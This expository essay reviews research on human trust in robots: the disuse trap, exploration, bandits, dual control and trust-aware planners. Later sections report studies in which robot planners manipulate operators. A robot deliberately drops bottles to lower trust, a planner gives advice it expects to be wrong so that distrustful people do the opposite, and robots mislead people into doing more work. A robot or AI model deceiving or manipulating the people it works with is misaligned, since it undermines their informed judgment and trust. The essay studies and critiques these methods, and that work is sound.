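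People's trust in robots differs in ways that could produce such camps. *Clustering Trust Dynamics in a Human-Robot Sequential Decision-Making Task* (2022) sorted participants into Bayesian decision makers, whose trust followed the evidence; oscillators, whose trust fluctuated widely; and disbelievers, whose trust stayed very low. Disbelievers had lower expectations of automation than the others. In the illustrative model, they would have a lower prior impression, so their conditions would differ and not just their starting trust.

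A system can also change abruptly without having alternative stable states. *Macroalgae size refuge from herbivory promotes alternative stable states on coral reefs* tested a simple reef model with many random combinations of settings. In about 70 percent of them, a small change in how much algae was eaten turned a coral reef into an algae-covered one. Yet the model had alternative stable states in only about 6 percent. Similarly, an operator may stop using a robot as soon as its success rate falls slightly, and start again as soon as the rate recovers.

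A system can be bistable even if its operators don't split into two groups. *A Comparison of Deterministic and Stochastic Modeling Approaches for Biochemical Reaction Systems* notes that researchers have observed bistable systems whose members form only one group. If every operator has a good first week with the robot, all of them may stay in autonomous mode, and no one will notice the other stable state until something goes badly wrong.

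## The cost and value of trying the robot again

An operator in the disuse trap can let the robot work for a while to find out whether it has improved. But they expect it to do worse than they would, so every task they hand over looks like a loss. This is a problem of exploration and exploitation. An operator who always works by hand only exploits, which means choosing the option that now looks best. Letting the robot work would be exploration, which means acting to learn about an option.

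Whether it is a mistake to stop using the robot depends on how much a trial could set back the work and how long its result would stay useful. If the robot goes back to its maker after five more tasks, there is little point in finding out how good it is. With a year of work ahead, finding out may be worth one bad morning.

### Why harsh judgments last

An operator who underrates a robot is less likely to discover the mistake than one who overrates it. Denrell and March (2001), in *Adaptation as Information Restriction*, call this the hot stove effect, after Mark Twain's cat, which sat on a hot stove lid once and afterward avoided cold ones too. The effect produces a bias against risky and new options that an observer could mistake for a dislike of risk or change.

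Slower learning reduces this bias because one bad experience counts for less. But Denrell and March point out that it also makes people more likely to persist with options that really are poor. An operator who forgives a robot's early failures is less likely to fall into the disuse trap but more likely to keep using a bad robot.

The bias can arise even if people never avoid an option completely. Denrell (2024), in *Adaptive Sampling Policies Imply Biased Beliefs*, gives the example of a learner who twice tries an option whose payoffs have a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 1. If the first two payoffs average more than zero, the learner tries the option ten more times, and otherwise only once more. The learner then estimates the option's value as the plain average of all the payoffs. The average estimate is −0.14, and about 59 percent of learners end up with an estimate below zero.

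A first impression carries more weight when fewer observations follow it. After k early observations and m later ones, the early ones make up k/(k + m) of the average. With k = 2, a lucky start of +1 shrinks to about 1/6 after ten more tries, while an unlucky start of −1 shrinks only to about −2/3 after one more. An operator who gives a distrusted robot one task a week instead of none would still tend to underrate it for a while. This bias fades as observations accumulate, but it persists if the operator stops using the robot altogether.

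Careful reasoning only partly solves the problem. Denrell shows that the beliefs of learners who update by Bayes' rule are right on average. But under standard assumptions, if these learners collect more observations after a good start, most of them end up below that average, while a minority end up further above it.

*The Attentional Learning Trap and How to Avoid It* (Rich and Gureckis, 2015) describes an experiment that shows a related bias in people. The 101 participants played beekeepers who decided whether to harvest honey from hives with different kinds of bees. Harvesting from a friendly kind earned them two cents, and harvesting from a dangerous kind cost them ten. A quarter of the kinds were dangerous, and a combination of two features, such as stripes and double wings, distinguished them from the rest. Some participants learned what harvesting would have earned or cost them even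 when they avoided a hive, while others learned this only by harvesting.

In a later test without feedback, participants who had always received feedback chose correctly 81.5 percent of the time, compared with 71.5 percent for those who had learned only from harvesting. The second group tended to judge bees by one feature, so they also avoided some friendly ones. A robot operator could make the same mistake. If the robot clips doorways only in poor light, an operator who thinks doorways are the problem will take over at every one and never see the robot pass through well-lit ones.

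The effect has limits. Participants who received feedback only when they harvested did so more at the start than those who always received it, which suggests that they valued the information. Their scores in the later test were not significantly lower, partly because a few participants who had always received feedback harvested from most hives, including dangerous ones. Rich and Gureckis add that the simple hot stove effect, with a single uncertain option, has been surprisingly hard to produce in the laboratory. People may explore more than they do in the simplest models, at least when mistakes cost a few cents.

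Some people leave automation unexplored without having had a bad experience with it. In *Levels of Automation for a Mobile Robot Teleoperated by a Caregiver* (2021), some users stopped using the automation after it failed or responded late. Others kept to the familiar arrow keys, which presumably worked well enough, and their choice didn't depend on their confidence in the robot.

### When trust reduces checking

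Overtrust lock-in differs from the hot stove effect because trust makes operators use the robot more but check it less. They can therefore see either more or fewer outcomes.

Suppose a wary operator gives the robot 10 of every 100 tasks and checks all 10, while a trusting operator gives it all 100 and checks 5. The trusting operator sees half as many outcomes despite using the robot ten times as much.

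Denrell proves that the bias reverses when a good impression leads to fewer observations. If the learner in the earlier example tried the option one more time after a good start and ten more times after a bad one, the average result would be +0.14 instead of −0.14. A lucky first week with a robot can therefore leave an operator too optimistic, even if they count only the tasks they checked. The locked-in operator also counts unchecked tasks as successes, which adds to the excess optimism.

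### What ten trial tasks are worth

A simple calculation shows when a distrustful operator should try the robot. Suppose the operator succeeds on 80 percent of tasks. They think there is a 30 percent chance that the robot is good and succeeds on 95 percent of tasks, and a 70 percent chance that it is poor and succeeds on 60 percent. The success rate they expect from the robot is

0.3 × 0.95 + 0.7 × 0.60 = 0.705.

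This is below 0.80, so for any single task the operator should work by hand. If they decide one task at a time, they will never use the robot, even though there is a 30 percent chance that it is much better than they are.

Now suppose that ten trial tasks would show for certain which kind of robot it is. Each trial task costs 0.80 − 0.705 = 0.095 successes on average, so the whole trial costs 0.95. If the robot is good, the operator uses it from then on and gains 0.15 successes per task. If it is poor, they return to manual mode and gain nothing. The average gain per later task is 0.3 × 0.15 = 0.045. With N tasks remaining, including the trial, its net value is

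V = 0.045 × (N − 10) − 0.95.

The trial increases the average number of successes if at least 32 tasks are left. With 100 tasks left, it gains about 3.1 successes on average. An operator with 20 tasks left is right to decline the trial, even if the robot is good.

Ten tasks would not reliably show whether the robot is good or poor. By Bayes' rule, the operator should switch to the robot if it succeeds on at least nine of the ten. A good robot does this 91 percent of the time and a poor one 5 percent of the time. The chance of rejecting a good robot or accepting a poor one reduces the gain per later task to about 0.035, so the trial is worthwhile if at least 38 tasks remain.

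The operator can also lose less by ending the trial at the robot's second failure, since nine successes are then impossible. With a poor robot, the trial would end after only about five tasks. Stopping early cuts the average loss from 0.95 to about 0.24 successes, and makes the trial worth running with as few as 18 tasks left.

A human operator may not respond to the result of a trial as strongly as Bayes' rule requires. In *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction*, people's beliefs moved only about half as far as the rule implies. Nine successes in ten should raise the operator's estimate of the robot from 70.5 to 87 percent. If the estimate rises only half that much, it reaches 79 percent, and the operator goes back to working by hand. Only a perfect run would persuade them to keep using the robot, and a good robot produces one 60 percent of the time. The operator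 can therefore need a longer trial than Bayes' rule suggests.

### One costly failure

The calculation treats all failures as equal. Suppose instead that one in every hundred robot failures is an accident, such as a fall down a stairwell, that cancels the value of 100 successes, and that the operator never causes such an accident. Each robot failure then does extra harm equal, on average, to the value of one success.

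The operator expects 2.95 failures in the ten trial tasks, so the expected loss during the original trial rises from 0.95 to 3.90 successes. A good robot still fails on 5 percent of tasks, which reduces its advantage over the operator from 0.15 to 0.10 successes per task and the average gain per later task from 0.045 to 0.03. The trial is now worthwhile only if more than 140 tasks remain. With 100 left, it goes from a gain of 3.1 successes to a loss of 1.2, although only about 3 trials in 100 would include an accident.

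If the accident cancelled out the value of 300 successes, even a good robot would have no advantage over the operator, so no amount of future work would justify the trial. The operator would also learn almost nothing from the ten tasks about how often such accidents happen. Refusing to try the robot in these conditions is a sensible choice, even though it may look like the disuse trap.

Whether the trial is worthwhile depends on how the risk differs between the two modes. If the operator's failures led to accidents as often as the robot's, every failure would count double in both modes, and the trial would again be worthwhile with 32 or more tasks.

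Klenske and Hennig (2015) point out in *Dual Control for Approximate Bayesian Reinforcement Learning* that a machine that learns in repeated episodes can start again after a mistake. In a single ongoing run, it cannot count on getting back to a familiar state, so it has to explore carefully enough to avoid disaster. Operators face the same constraint if they can try the robot only on real missions.

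### How a good learner can settle on the worse option

Mathematicians study this kind of choice as the two-armed bandit problem, named after slot machines. A player repeatedly chooses between two options with unknown success rates and sees only the result of the option they chose. In the robot version, the operator knows the success rate of manual mode but has to learn the robot's.

A player who always picks the option with the best record so far can easily get stuck. Keskin and Zeevi (2017), in *On Incomplete Learning and Certainty-Equivalence Control*, explain that choosing one option reveals nothing about the other, so in most settings such a player has some chance of staying with the worse one forever.

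In 1974 the economist Michael Rothschild proved that even players who plan perfectly and take the value of information into account may never identify the better option if they give later rewards less weight than earlier ones. He called this incomplete learning.

In the robot example, suppose the operator has 100 tasks left and sensibly starts a trial, but the robot fails on its first two tasks. A good robot does this one time in 400. The operator's estimate of the chance that the robot is good falls from 30 percent to 0.7 percent. Giving the robot one more task would mean about 0.2 fewer successes on average. Even if that task showed for certain whether the robot is good, the information would add at most 0.1 successes over the remaining tasks. The best decision is therefore to stop using the robot, and if it is good, the operator never finds out.

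Discounting can rule out the trial from the beginning. Suppose each task counts δ times as much as the one before. The original ten-task trial, even with endless work ahead, pays only if

δ¹⁰ > 0.095/(0.095 + 0.045) ≈ 0.68,

which requires δ to be above about 0.962. An operator who values each task 4 percent less than the previous one would never run it.

Easley and Kiefer (1988), in *Controlling a Stochastic Process with Unknown Parameters*, extended the question to a broad class of decisions with discounting. Under general conditions, beliefs eventually settle, but not always on the truth. Complete learning is the best policy only in some cases.

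The result depends on how much later rewards count. Jacko (2019), in *The Finite-Horizon Two-Armed Bandit Problem with Binary Responses*, notes that the Gittins index, a standard rule for choosing between options, can lead to incomplete learning only if later rewards count less than earlier ones. If they count equally and the work never ends, the rule eventually finds the better option. In practice all work ends, so some good robots will stay idle even under excellent operators. An operator who is wrong about the robot has therefore decided badly only if, given what they knew, a trial was worth running and they did not run it.

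Repairing or improving the robot may not help either. Keskin and Zeevi study decisions that can vary continuously, such as a price. They find that small variations in the decision can prevent incomplete learning, while similar fluctuations in the unknown quantity (here, the robot's reliability) may not. They also prove that learners can escape incomplete learning by discarding old observations. But for an operator who works only by hand, forgetting the robot's failures helps only if it leaves the operator with a better opinion of the robot.

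### When caution stops the learning

Control engineers met a similar problem with adaptive controllers, which estimate how a system responds to their actions while controlling it. If a controller acts weakly when its estimates are uncertain, it may gain too little information to improve them and practically stop acting. Engineers call this the turn-off phenomenon, which Wittenmark (1971) examined in *On the Turn Off Phenomenon in Adaptive Control*.

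Klenske and Hennig give a version with one unknown parameter. Let x be the distance from a target of zero and u the controller's action. At the next step,

x(next) = ax + bu + ξ,

where ξ is random noise with variance Q. The controller knows a but not b, the effect of its action. Its estimate of b is μ, and the variance of that estimate is σ².

The controller wants a small squared error at the next step, and it also pays λu² for acting. Because b is uncertain, a stronger action makes the outcome less predictable and adds σ²u² to the expected squared error. The best action for the next step alone is

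u = −aμx/(λ + σ² + μ²).

The minus sign means that the controller pushes x back toward zero. Since σ² is in the denominator, the push weakens as uncertainty grows. The uncertainty that remains after the action is

σ²(next) = σ²Q/(Q + u²σ²).

If u is close to zero, this is almost the same as before.

For example, suppose a = x = Q = 1, μ = 0.5, λ = 0 and σ² = 10. A controller that ignored its uncertainty would choose u = −2, which would lower σ² to 0.24. The cautious controller chooses u ≈ −0.05, which lowers σ² only to 9.8.

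The problem is worse if b changes over time, because uncertainty then grows between steps. With these numbers, one cautious action can reduce σ² by at most 0.25. If changes in b add 0.3 to σ² at every step and x stays at 1, σ² grows and the controller acts less each time. Ritschel's lecture *Stochastic Adaptive Control* (Technical University of Denmark, 2026) accordingly recommends cautious control only for systems whose parameters are constant or nearly so.

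Each part of the formula has a rough counterpart in the work of an operator and a robot:

| Symbol | In the control problem | For the operator and robot |
|---|---|---|
| x | Distance from the target | Work still to do |
| a | How much of that distance carries over to the next step | How much unfinished work carries over |
| u | Strength of the action | How much work the operator gives the robot |
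| b | True effect of the action | How much of that work the robot gets done |
| μ | Estimate of b | The operator's trust |
| σ² | Uncertainty about b | How unsure the operator is about the robot |
| λ | Cost of acting | Effort of handing over and supervising |
| Q | Size of the random noise | Luck that obscures the robot's contribution |

The analogy works best for an operator who keeps a robot idle because they are unsure what it will do. It is weaker for an operator who is sure the robot is bad. That operator has a low μ and a low σ², so the effort of delegating, rather than caution, keeps u low.

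Uncertainty also affects the controller differently from the operator in the trial example. The controller avoids actions with unpredictable outcomes because they could lead to large errors. The operator counts successes and works by hand only because 70.5 percent is less than 80 percent. More uncertainty around the same average would make a trial more attractive to that operator, since the robot might turn out to be even better. An operator who fears a rare accident would act more like the controller.

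The other big difference between the disuse trap and turn-off is that an operator who stops using the robot can do the work by hand. When a controller stops acting, the error goes uncorrected. If x then grows, the formula gives a stronger action, which produces new information. Manual work prevents a backlog that would force the operator to use the robot again. In this respect the disuse trap may be harder to leave than turn-off, except for an operator with more work than they can handle.

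The cautious formula fails because it accounts for only one step. It is optimal for the last action, when there is no later step in which to use new information. Around 1960 the control theorist Feldbaum proposed dual control, in which a controller chooses actions both to steer the system and to learn about it. In a two-step example, Klenske and Hennig find that the expected cost is lowest for first actions on either side of zero, because a push in either direction gives information about the system.

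Fully optimal dual control requires too much computation for most systems. According to *Adaptive dual control* (Wittenmark, 2002), many practical methods start with a cautious controller and add some active probing. Ritschel lists several ways to add probing, such as setting a minimum strength for actions, capping the uncertainty, rewarding actions that reduce it, or adding small disturbances. For robots, a trial on a fixed schedule would serve the same purpose as a minimum action strength.

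### Who chooses the trial, who pays and who benefits

So far one operator has chosen the trial, borne any loss from it and kept the benefit. If these roles are split between people, a worthwhile trial might not happen.

Suppose ten operators with identical robots each have ten tasks left. If one of them runs the original ten-task trial, that operator loses 0.95 successes on average and has no tasks left in which to use the result. The other nine gain 0.45 each, or 4.05 together. The group gains 3.1 successes overall, but no operator has a self-interested reason to run the trial. The gain also depends on the nine believing a colleague's report over their own bad impression of the robot.

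A manager responsible for all 100 tasks has a reason to order the trial, but the operator who runs it may look worse than their colleagues for a day and have to answer for the robot's failures. It seems fair to judge that operator by the quality of the trial rather than the number of successes.

Trying the robot again may also harm the people it serves. Clinical trials raise the same problem, and Jacko traces the mathematics of bandits back to a 1933 paper by the biostatistician William Thompson, who had medical treatment in mind. A patient who receives the worse treatment helps later patients but does not benefit. Similarly, if a rescue team tries a distrusted robot during a real search, the victims it misses are harmed, while the information gained helps people in later disasters. The trial calculation adds up successes regardless of who benefits, so it cannot show that harming some people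 to help others is fair. Testing the robot at a practice site, where one is available, avoids much of this problem.

*Human-Robot Team Performance Compared to Full Robot Autonomy* (2022) reports on 16 search-and-rescue missions adapted from a robotics competition, some run by human-robot teams and others by the robots alone. One operator recalled struggling with the urge to step in: "you just want to take over because you don't trust them." After a mission in which the robots worked alone, this operator thought they had probably been less efficient than when a person could intervene, but that watching such a mission would show new team members what the robots could do. The operator did not have to decide whether to hold back, because the experiment required it, and no real victims were at risk. These are one operator's impressions, and the interviews did not test whether watching the robots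 changed how people used them.

Software can also choose the trial. *Learning to Optimize Autonomy in Competence-Aware Systems* (2020) describes a delivery robot that learns from human feedback how much autonomy it can handle. Its expected costs rose sharply in the early episodes, then declined as it learned to predict the feedback. The benefit lasts, but a person has to supply the feedback, which may be too much work to be worthwhile, according to the paper. A robot that chose its own trials to learn about its operator's trust would also raise the question of who bears the burden of those trials.

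A successful trial may also have a drawback that appears only much later. The calculation assumes that the operator would always succeed on 80 percent of tasks, but operators who keep working by hand may improve. Huang and Vishnoi model two identical people, only one of whom can delegate to AI. Delegating can produce better results at first and worse ones later, because the person without AI keeps practicing. The more capable the AI, the longer the early advantage can last, so even a trial of several months might end before the drawback became visible. The later disadvantage depends on their assumption that practice eventually makes a person better than the AI. An operator whose success rate would have stayed at 80 percent loses nothing by handing the work to a robot that succeeds on 95 percent, as long as the robot keeps working.

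## Robot actions that test or change the operator's trust

An operator or manager can decide to give a distrusted robot another trial, but the robot's planning software can also choose which task to attempt and when. Software that takes the operator's trust into account can choose a task to reveal how much the operator trusts the robot, to raise trust by showing what the robot does well, or to lower trust that is too high, so that the operator steps in before the robot fails. Trust probing means choosing an action partly for what it will reveal about the operator's trust.

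One action can serve several of these aims. If the maze robot starts toward a wide doorway, the software detects whether the operator lets it continue, and the operator may see it get through. The aims can also conflict, because operators show their distrust most clearly on tasks that worry them, and a failure on those tasks would often reduce trust the most.

### What an intervention reveals

Software often infers trust from interventions. The robot starts a task, and the operator either lets it finish or takes over. By Bayes' rule, what the operator does changes the odds that their trust is high:

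odds after = odds before × P(behavior | high trust) / P(behavior | low trust).

In manual mode, the operator has no robot actions to interrupt. Switching to manual mode may have been a sign of distrust, but another minute of steering adds little evidence, because operators who have settled into driving will probably keep driving whether or not they now trust the robot. The disuse trap therefore limits both the operator's evidence about the robot and the software's evidence about the operator's trust. If a colleague's praise for the robot has restored that trust, the software may not detect the change until the robot attempts something.

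Suppose high and low trust are equally likely at first, and operators intervene on a low-risk task 10 percent of the time if their trust is high and 60 percent if it is low. The robot attempts the task and the operator doesn't intervene. The probability of high trust rises to

(0.5 × 0.9) / (0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.4) ≈ 0.69.

A second task without intervention raises the probability to 84 percent, if trust has not changed between the two tasks. An intervention on the first task would have been stronger evidence, lowering the probability to 14 percent.

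A robot action can test an operator's trust only if trusting and distrustful operators respond to it differently. *Trust-Aware Assistance Seeking in Human-Supervised Autonomy* (Mangalindan, Rovira and Srivastava, 2024) estimated these responses for people supervising a simulated robot that collected objects from grocery shelves. On easy tasks, supervisors let the robot continue 100 percent of the time when their trust was high and 97 percent when it was low. On hard tasks, where an obstacle blocked the robot's direct path to the object, the figures were 94 and 43 percent.

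By Bayes' rule, if the operator didn't intervene in an easy task, a 50 percent chance that the operator's trust is high would rise only to 51 percent. For a hard task it would rise to 69 percent, as in the example above, but the robot failed a quarter of the hard tasks it attempted. The 60 percent intervention rate in the example may therefore be too high for a task that carries little risk. A good probe has to look risky enough to make a distrustful operator step in, but it also has to do little harm if the robot fails.

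Operators may also leave the robot alone because they are busy. In *Assistance-Seeking in Human-Supervised Autonomy* (Mangalindan and Srivastava, 2024), 11 people supervised the same kind of robot while keeping a cursor on a moving ball. They interrupted the robot about half as often as people without the second task had in an earlier study. In the fitted model, a one-point rise in engagement with the ball had twice the effect of a one-point rise in trust on whether people let the robot continue with a hard task. With engagement at 8 out of 10, a person whose trust is 3 would let it continue 75 percent of the time, compared with 87 percent for a person whose trust is 7. If those two trust levels were equally likely beforehand, seeing the operator let the robot continue would raise the probability of the higher one only to 54 percent. Software that ignored the second task would therefore overestimate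 a busy operator's trust.

### Planning when trust is hidden

Chen, Nikolaidis and colleagues (2018), in *Trust-Aware Decision Making for Human-Robot Collaboration*, built a planner that combines probing with the effort to change trust. A robot arm clears three plastic water bottles, a can of fish and a wine glass from a table. Each time it reaches for an object, the person can let it continue or stop it and move the object by hand. The team scores points as follows:

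| Outcome | Bottle | Fish can | Wine glass |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robot succeeds | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Robot fails | 0 | −4 | −9 |
| Person takes over | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The planner treats this as a partially observable Markov decision process, or POMDP, a standard model for planning when part of the situation is hidden. The planner can see which objects are left but not the person's trust, θ, which runs from 1 to 7. It therefore keeps a probability b(θ) for each level. After each object, it updates these probabilities:

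b′(θ′) ∝ Σ_θ p(θ′ | θ, e) × p(h | θ) × b(θ).

Here h is what the person did and e is what then happened to the object. The term p(h | θ) works like the intervention rates in the probe calculation, and p(θ′ | θ, e) accounts for how trust changes after the person sees a success or a failure.

The planner chooses the action with the highest expected total reward over the whole task, weighting each step's reward 1 percent less than the previous step's. An action that earns little now can therefore be the best choice if it reveals or changes the person's trust before the robot gets to the wine glass. A planner that considered only the next object would gain nothing by testing trust.

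Chen and colleagues estimated the two probability terms from data on 222 people who did the task online with videos of the robot and rated their trust after each object. Trust rose when the robot succeeded and fell when it failed. When people took over, trust stayed the same or fell slightly, which supports the premise that trust does not recover while the operator does the work.

The model of the person's choice also shows which objects make good probes. If q is the person's belief that the robot will succeed, which depends on their trust, they let it continue with probability

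P = 1 / (1 + exp(−[q r_S + (1 − q) r_F])),

where r_S and r_F are the points for success and failure. For a bottle, this gives 73 percent for someone certain the robot will succeed and 50 percent for someone certain it will fail. For the can, the figures are 88 and 2 percent. Letting the robot take the can therefore reveals much more about trust, and a failure costs less than half as much as with the glass.

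Including trust improved the model's fit to people's choices only slightly. The log-likelihood, a measure of fit, rose from −156.4 to −153.4, even though the model with trust had several more parameters.

### The table-clearing experiments

Chen and colleagues compared this planner with one that ignored trust. They tested the two planners online with 201 people, who watched videos, and in a laboratory with 20 people and a real robot. The robot never failed in either experiment, so every intervention lost points.

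The planner that ignored trust began with the wine glass, which was worth the most, then took the can and the bottles. The trust-aware planner began with the bottles, which people were more willing to leave to the robot, and took the glass last. Its teams scored 0.4 standard deviations higher online and 1.5 higher in the laboratory. Online, people intervened 54 percent less often on the can and 31 percent less often on the glass. In the laboratory, nobody intervened on the can, and interventions on the glass fell by 71 percent.

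Trust developed similarly with both planners. Chen and colleagues think this is partly because early successes have a larger effect, so people who let the robot take the glass first gained more trust when it succeeded. The trust-aware planner did better mainly because it left the glass until people had seen the robot succeed. When its model allowed for the stronger effect of early successes, it moved the can up to second in the order.

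These results apply to a robot that acts unless someone stops it. Even people who stopped it from handling the glass later saw it handle other objects. In the disuse trap, the operator has to switch the robot on first, so changing the order of tasks doesn't help if the robot never starts one. The planner also treats the robot's abilities as known and fixed, while the trap often involves a robot that has been repaired.

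### Failing on purpose

The trust-aware planner can also act to lower trust. Chen and colleagues explored this only in computed plans and simulations, with a robot that broke the wine glass 90 percent of the time. Letting this robot take the glass loses an average of 7.8 points, so the person should take over.

At first, the planner could not make the robot fail on purpose. It had the robot start with the glass, because people's trust was lowest at the beginning and they were most likely to stop the robot then. Chen and colleagues then allowed deliberate failures and cut the reward for moving a bottle from 1 point to 0.3. With these changes, the planner used the can to test the person's trust. If the person stopped the robot, their trust was probably low already, and the robot soon went for the glass. If the person let it take the can, the robot deliberately failed with the bottles before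 reaching for the glass.

The lower reward makes deliberate failure much more attractive. Failing with all three bottles loses 0.9 points, so it is worthwhile if it makes the person at least 12 percentage points less likely to leave the glass to the robot. At the original reward, it would lose 3 points and would have to lower that likelihood by about 38 percentage points.

In 10,000 simulated runs, this planner averaged −1.33 points, compared with −1.67 for one designed to maximize trust. The difference is only 0.1 standard deviations, but it shows that more trust isn't always better for the team. Nobody tested whether real people would respond to staged failures as the model predicts.

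### When the planner expects people to do the opposite

A planner's behavior depends heavily on its model of how people act when they distrust the robot. Guo, Shi and Yang showed this in *Reverse Psychology in Trust-Aware Human-Robot Interaction* (2021), using simulations of a person and a robot searching 15 sites for threats. The robot scans each site first and recommends whether the person should wear heavy protective gear.

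The person's trust in the robot is α/(α + β), where α grows by 10 when the robot's recommendation proves right and β grows by 20 when it proves wrong. The person follows the recommendation with a probability equal to their trust. If they don't follow it, they rely on their own information in the disuse model and do the opposite of the recommendation in the reverse psychology model.

Under the reverse-psychology model, very low trust is as useful to the planner as very high trust. A person with a trust of 0.1 does the opposite of what the robot advises 90 percent of the time, so the robot can get them to wear the gear by advising against it. The bad advice lowers their trust further, which makes them easier to steer this way. When trust starts below about one half, the planner gives advice that is probably wrong by its own estimate. It has no reason to do this under the disuse model, because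 the robot has better information than the person and gains nothing when the person ignores its advice.

Guo and colleagues tried to correct the manipulation with a trust-seeking reward:

R_t(k) = R_m(k) + λ(k) × 1[trust rises].

Here R_m(k) is the mission reward at site k, and the last factor is 1 if the recommendation raises trust and 0 otherwise. The bonus, λ(k), is about 30 points at the first site and almost zero at the last. A wrong decision about the gear loses 44 to 49 points.

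The bonus made little difference to the mission when trust started at 0.67. When it started at 0.33 and the robot's sensors were accurate, the average mission costs were as follows, with lower numbers better:

| What the planner assumed | Cost if people do the opposite | Cost if people use their own judgment | Final trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reverse psychology, no bonus | 768 | 809 | 0.22 |
| Reverse psychology, with bonus | 833 | 763 | 0.35 |
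| Disuse, no bonus | 878 | 711 | 0.48 |

Manipulation helps only if people do the opposite of what the robot advises. If they use their own judgment instead, the manipulative planner does worst. The bonus reduces that loss, but trust still ends only slightly above where it started, while the planner that assumed disuse raised it to 0.48 without a bonus. A designer who doubts that operators will reliably do the opposite would do better to change the planner's assumption about them than to add a bonus. The evidence for reverse psychology that Guo and colleagues cite comes from interactions between people.

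### Robots that ask for help

A robot can also respond to low trust by asking the operator to do the task. In the grocery experiment by Mangalindan and colleagues, the robot could try to collect each object itself or ask the supervisor to collect it with a joystick. The team earned 3 points if the robot succeeded, 1 if it asked for help and 0 if the supervisor interrupted it, and lost 4 if it failed.

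The researchers used data from 33 people to estimate how each event affected trust, which their model treats as either high or low. When trust was low, a success on a hard task restored it 64 percent of the time and a request for help on a hard task 13 percent of the time. They suggest that supervisors saw the request as a sign of caution. The estimates for low trust are uncertain, and the standard error for requests (17 percentage points) is larger than the estimate itself.

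Under the policy they computed from these estimates, the robot never asks for help on easy tasks. On hard tasks, it asks unless the probability of high trust is above about 73 percent. In a second experiment, 18 people worked with a robot using this policy and with one that never asked for help, regardless of trust. The median score was 84 with the trust-aware policy and 69 with the other. Trust ratings afterward were also higher with the trust-aware policy, at 50.7 compared with 44.9.

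Part of the higher score comes from the scoring rules, which give a point for a request for help and none for an interruption, although the supervisor does the same work in both cases. Planning ahead also seems to contribute little to the policy. If the supervisor lets the robot attempt a hard task, the average score is 0.75 × 3 − 0.25 × 4 = 1.25. Allowing for interruptions, an attempt averages 1.18 points when trust is high and 0.54 when it is low, while a request always earns 1. If only the next task counts, the two choices have equal average scores when the probability of high trust is 73 percent, which is also the policy's threshold.

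Asking for help may also be a slow way out of distrust. By the same estimates, attempting a hard task restores trust about 29 percent of the time when it is low, even allowing for interruptions and failures. That is more than twice as often as asking does. The software also learns nothing about trust from a request, because supervisors always helped when asked. If it starts from a 50 percent chance of high trust, five requests on hard tasks raise its estimate above 73 percent, but only because the model assumes that each request makes high trust more likely.

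The experiment with the moving ball suggests that the effect of a request depends on how much the person already trusts the robot. In the model by Mangalindan and Srivastava, trust after a request on a hard task is

T(next) = 0.92T + 0.52.

In the model, a request from the robot raises trust below 6.5 and lowers trust above it. Participants' average trust rating was about 7 after a request, between the averages after successes and after failures. A policy based on this model scored a median of 65.75 points, compared with 57 for a policy that never made requests, but the comparison included only five people.

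### Costly signals

Operators may distrust a robot's intentions as well as its competence. In *Planning for Signaling in Low-Trust Environments*, Rani, Caglar and Sreedharan (2026) consider a cleaning robot whose owner fears it might steal valuables. A promise not to steal would not reassure the owner, since a thieving robot could make the same promise. Economists' answer is a costly signal, an action that an untrustworthy party would lose too much by imitating.

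Rani and colleagues tested two such signals. In preemptive commitment, the robot gives up the ability to do harm, for example by closing the door to the room with the valuables so it cannot get back in. This is possible only where the robot can take an irreversible step. In legible avoidance, the robot still completes its task but takes a longer route that keeps it away from the valuables.

Thirty people watched simulated robots that each used one of the signals, and one that simply took the best route. They had to protect a valuable item from a robot that an unknown person had put there with unknown intentions, and they could stop the robot at any time. Neither signal significantly raised overall trust. But legible avoidance made the robot seem more predictable, and participants rated its intent to do damage at 1.4 out of 7 on average, compared with 2.4 for the robot that took the best route.

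Preemptive commitment may have backfired. Eight of the 30 people stopped the robot that used it, compared with four for the best route and two for legible avoidance. Rani and colleagues suggest that people stopped the robot because it had to approach the valuable item to make its commitment. They also note that people may react differently when more is at stake than in these simple simulations.

An operator who fears that the robot will clip a doorway learns nothing about that risk from watching it detour around the valuables. Costly signals like this detour can help with the disuse trap mainly by making people willing to let the robot start, and its work can then provide evidence of competence.

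### Whether easy successes should count

Starting with easy tasks may build more trust than the robot's reliability justifies. In the table-clearing experiments, people who had seen the robot move bottles and a can were more willing to let it take the glass. They were right to do so only because this robot never failed. With the robot that broke the glass 90 percent of the time, the same order would have encouraged people to make the serious mistake of letting it take the glass.

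Suppose a robot that can handle glasses moves a bottle successfully 99 percent of the time, and one that can't does so 95 percent of the time. An operator who sees a 50 percent chance that the robot can handle glasses should raise that to only 53 percent after three successes with bottles. If the success rates with the can are 95 and 60 percent, a single success with it should raise the estimate from 50 to 61 percent.

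The supervisors in the grocery experiment seem to have reasoned more like this, since Mangalindan and colleagues estimated that success on an easy task never restored low trust. One possible reason for the difference is that people at the table were meeting the robot for the first time, while these supervisors had already lost trust in theirs. Operators in the disuse trap have usually lost trust too, so a run of easy successes may do little to restore it.

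The objection is therefore sound if every demonstration is easy, but much weaker if the tasks get harder step by step and test the skill the operator doubts. The table-clearing robot could move a plastic wine glass before a real one. An operator who worries about doorways would learn more from watching the robot try a narrow doorway with padded edges than from watching it drive down ten open corridors.

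### Whether the robot may mislead its operator

A robot that deliberately drops bottles makes the person underestimate its ability with bottles so that they will correctly take over the glass. Chen and colleagues represent trust as a single number, so in their model a dropped bottle lowers the person's expectations of the robot for every object. If the two kept working together, the person might start taking over bottles as well, and correcting overtrust could then lead to a disuse trap. The method also assumes that people do not expect the robot to deceive them. Someone who learned that the failures were staged would have reason to doubt the robot's successes too.

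A robot may be able to deceive people without their noticing. In *Robots that Take Advantage of Human Trust* (Losey and Sadigh, 2019), ten people balanced a simulated pendulum with help from a robot. In some trials, the robot unbalanced the pendulum at the start to make people do more of the work. They did more, but the pendulum stayed upright for less of the time. They wrongly concluded that keeping it upright was not the robot's goal, yet they felt they understood the robot about as well as when it simply helped.

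The method can also serve the robot's goals at the person's expense. In an example by Losey and Sadigh, a robot and a person both want plates on a table, but each would rather the other carried them. The robot brings one plate although it could carry two, and a trusting person concludes that carrying is hard for it and brings the rest. The robot's score rises from 2.4 to 2.8, and the person's falls from 4 to 2. Losey and Sadigh see a possible use in rehabilitation, where robots often help patients too much. A patient could agree to the method in advance, which the person in the plate example did not do.

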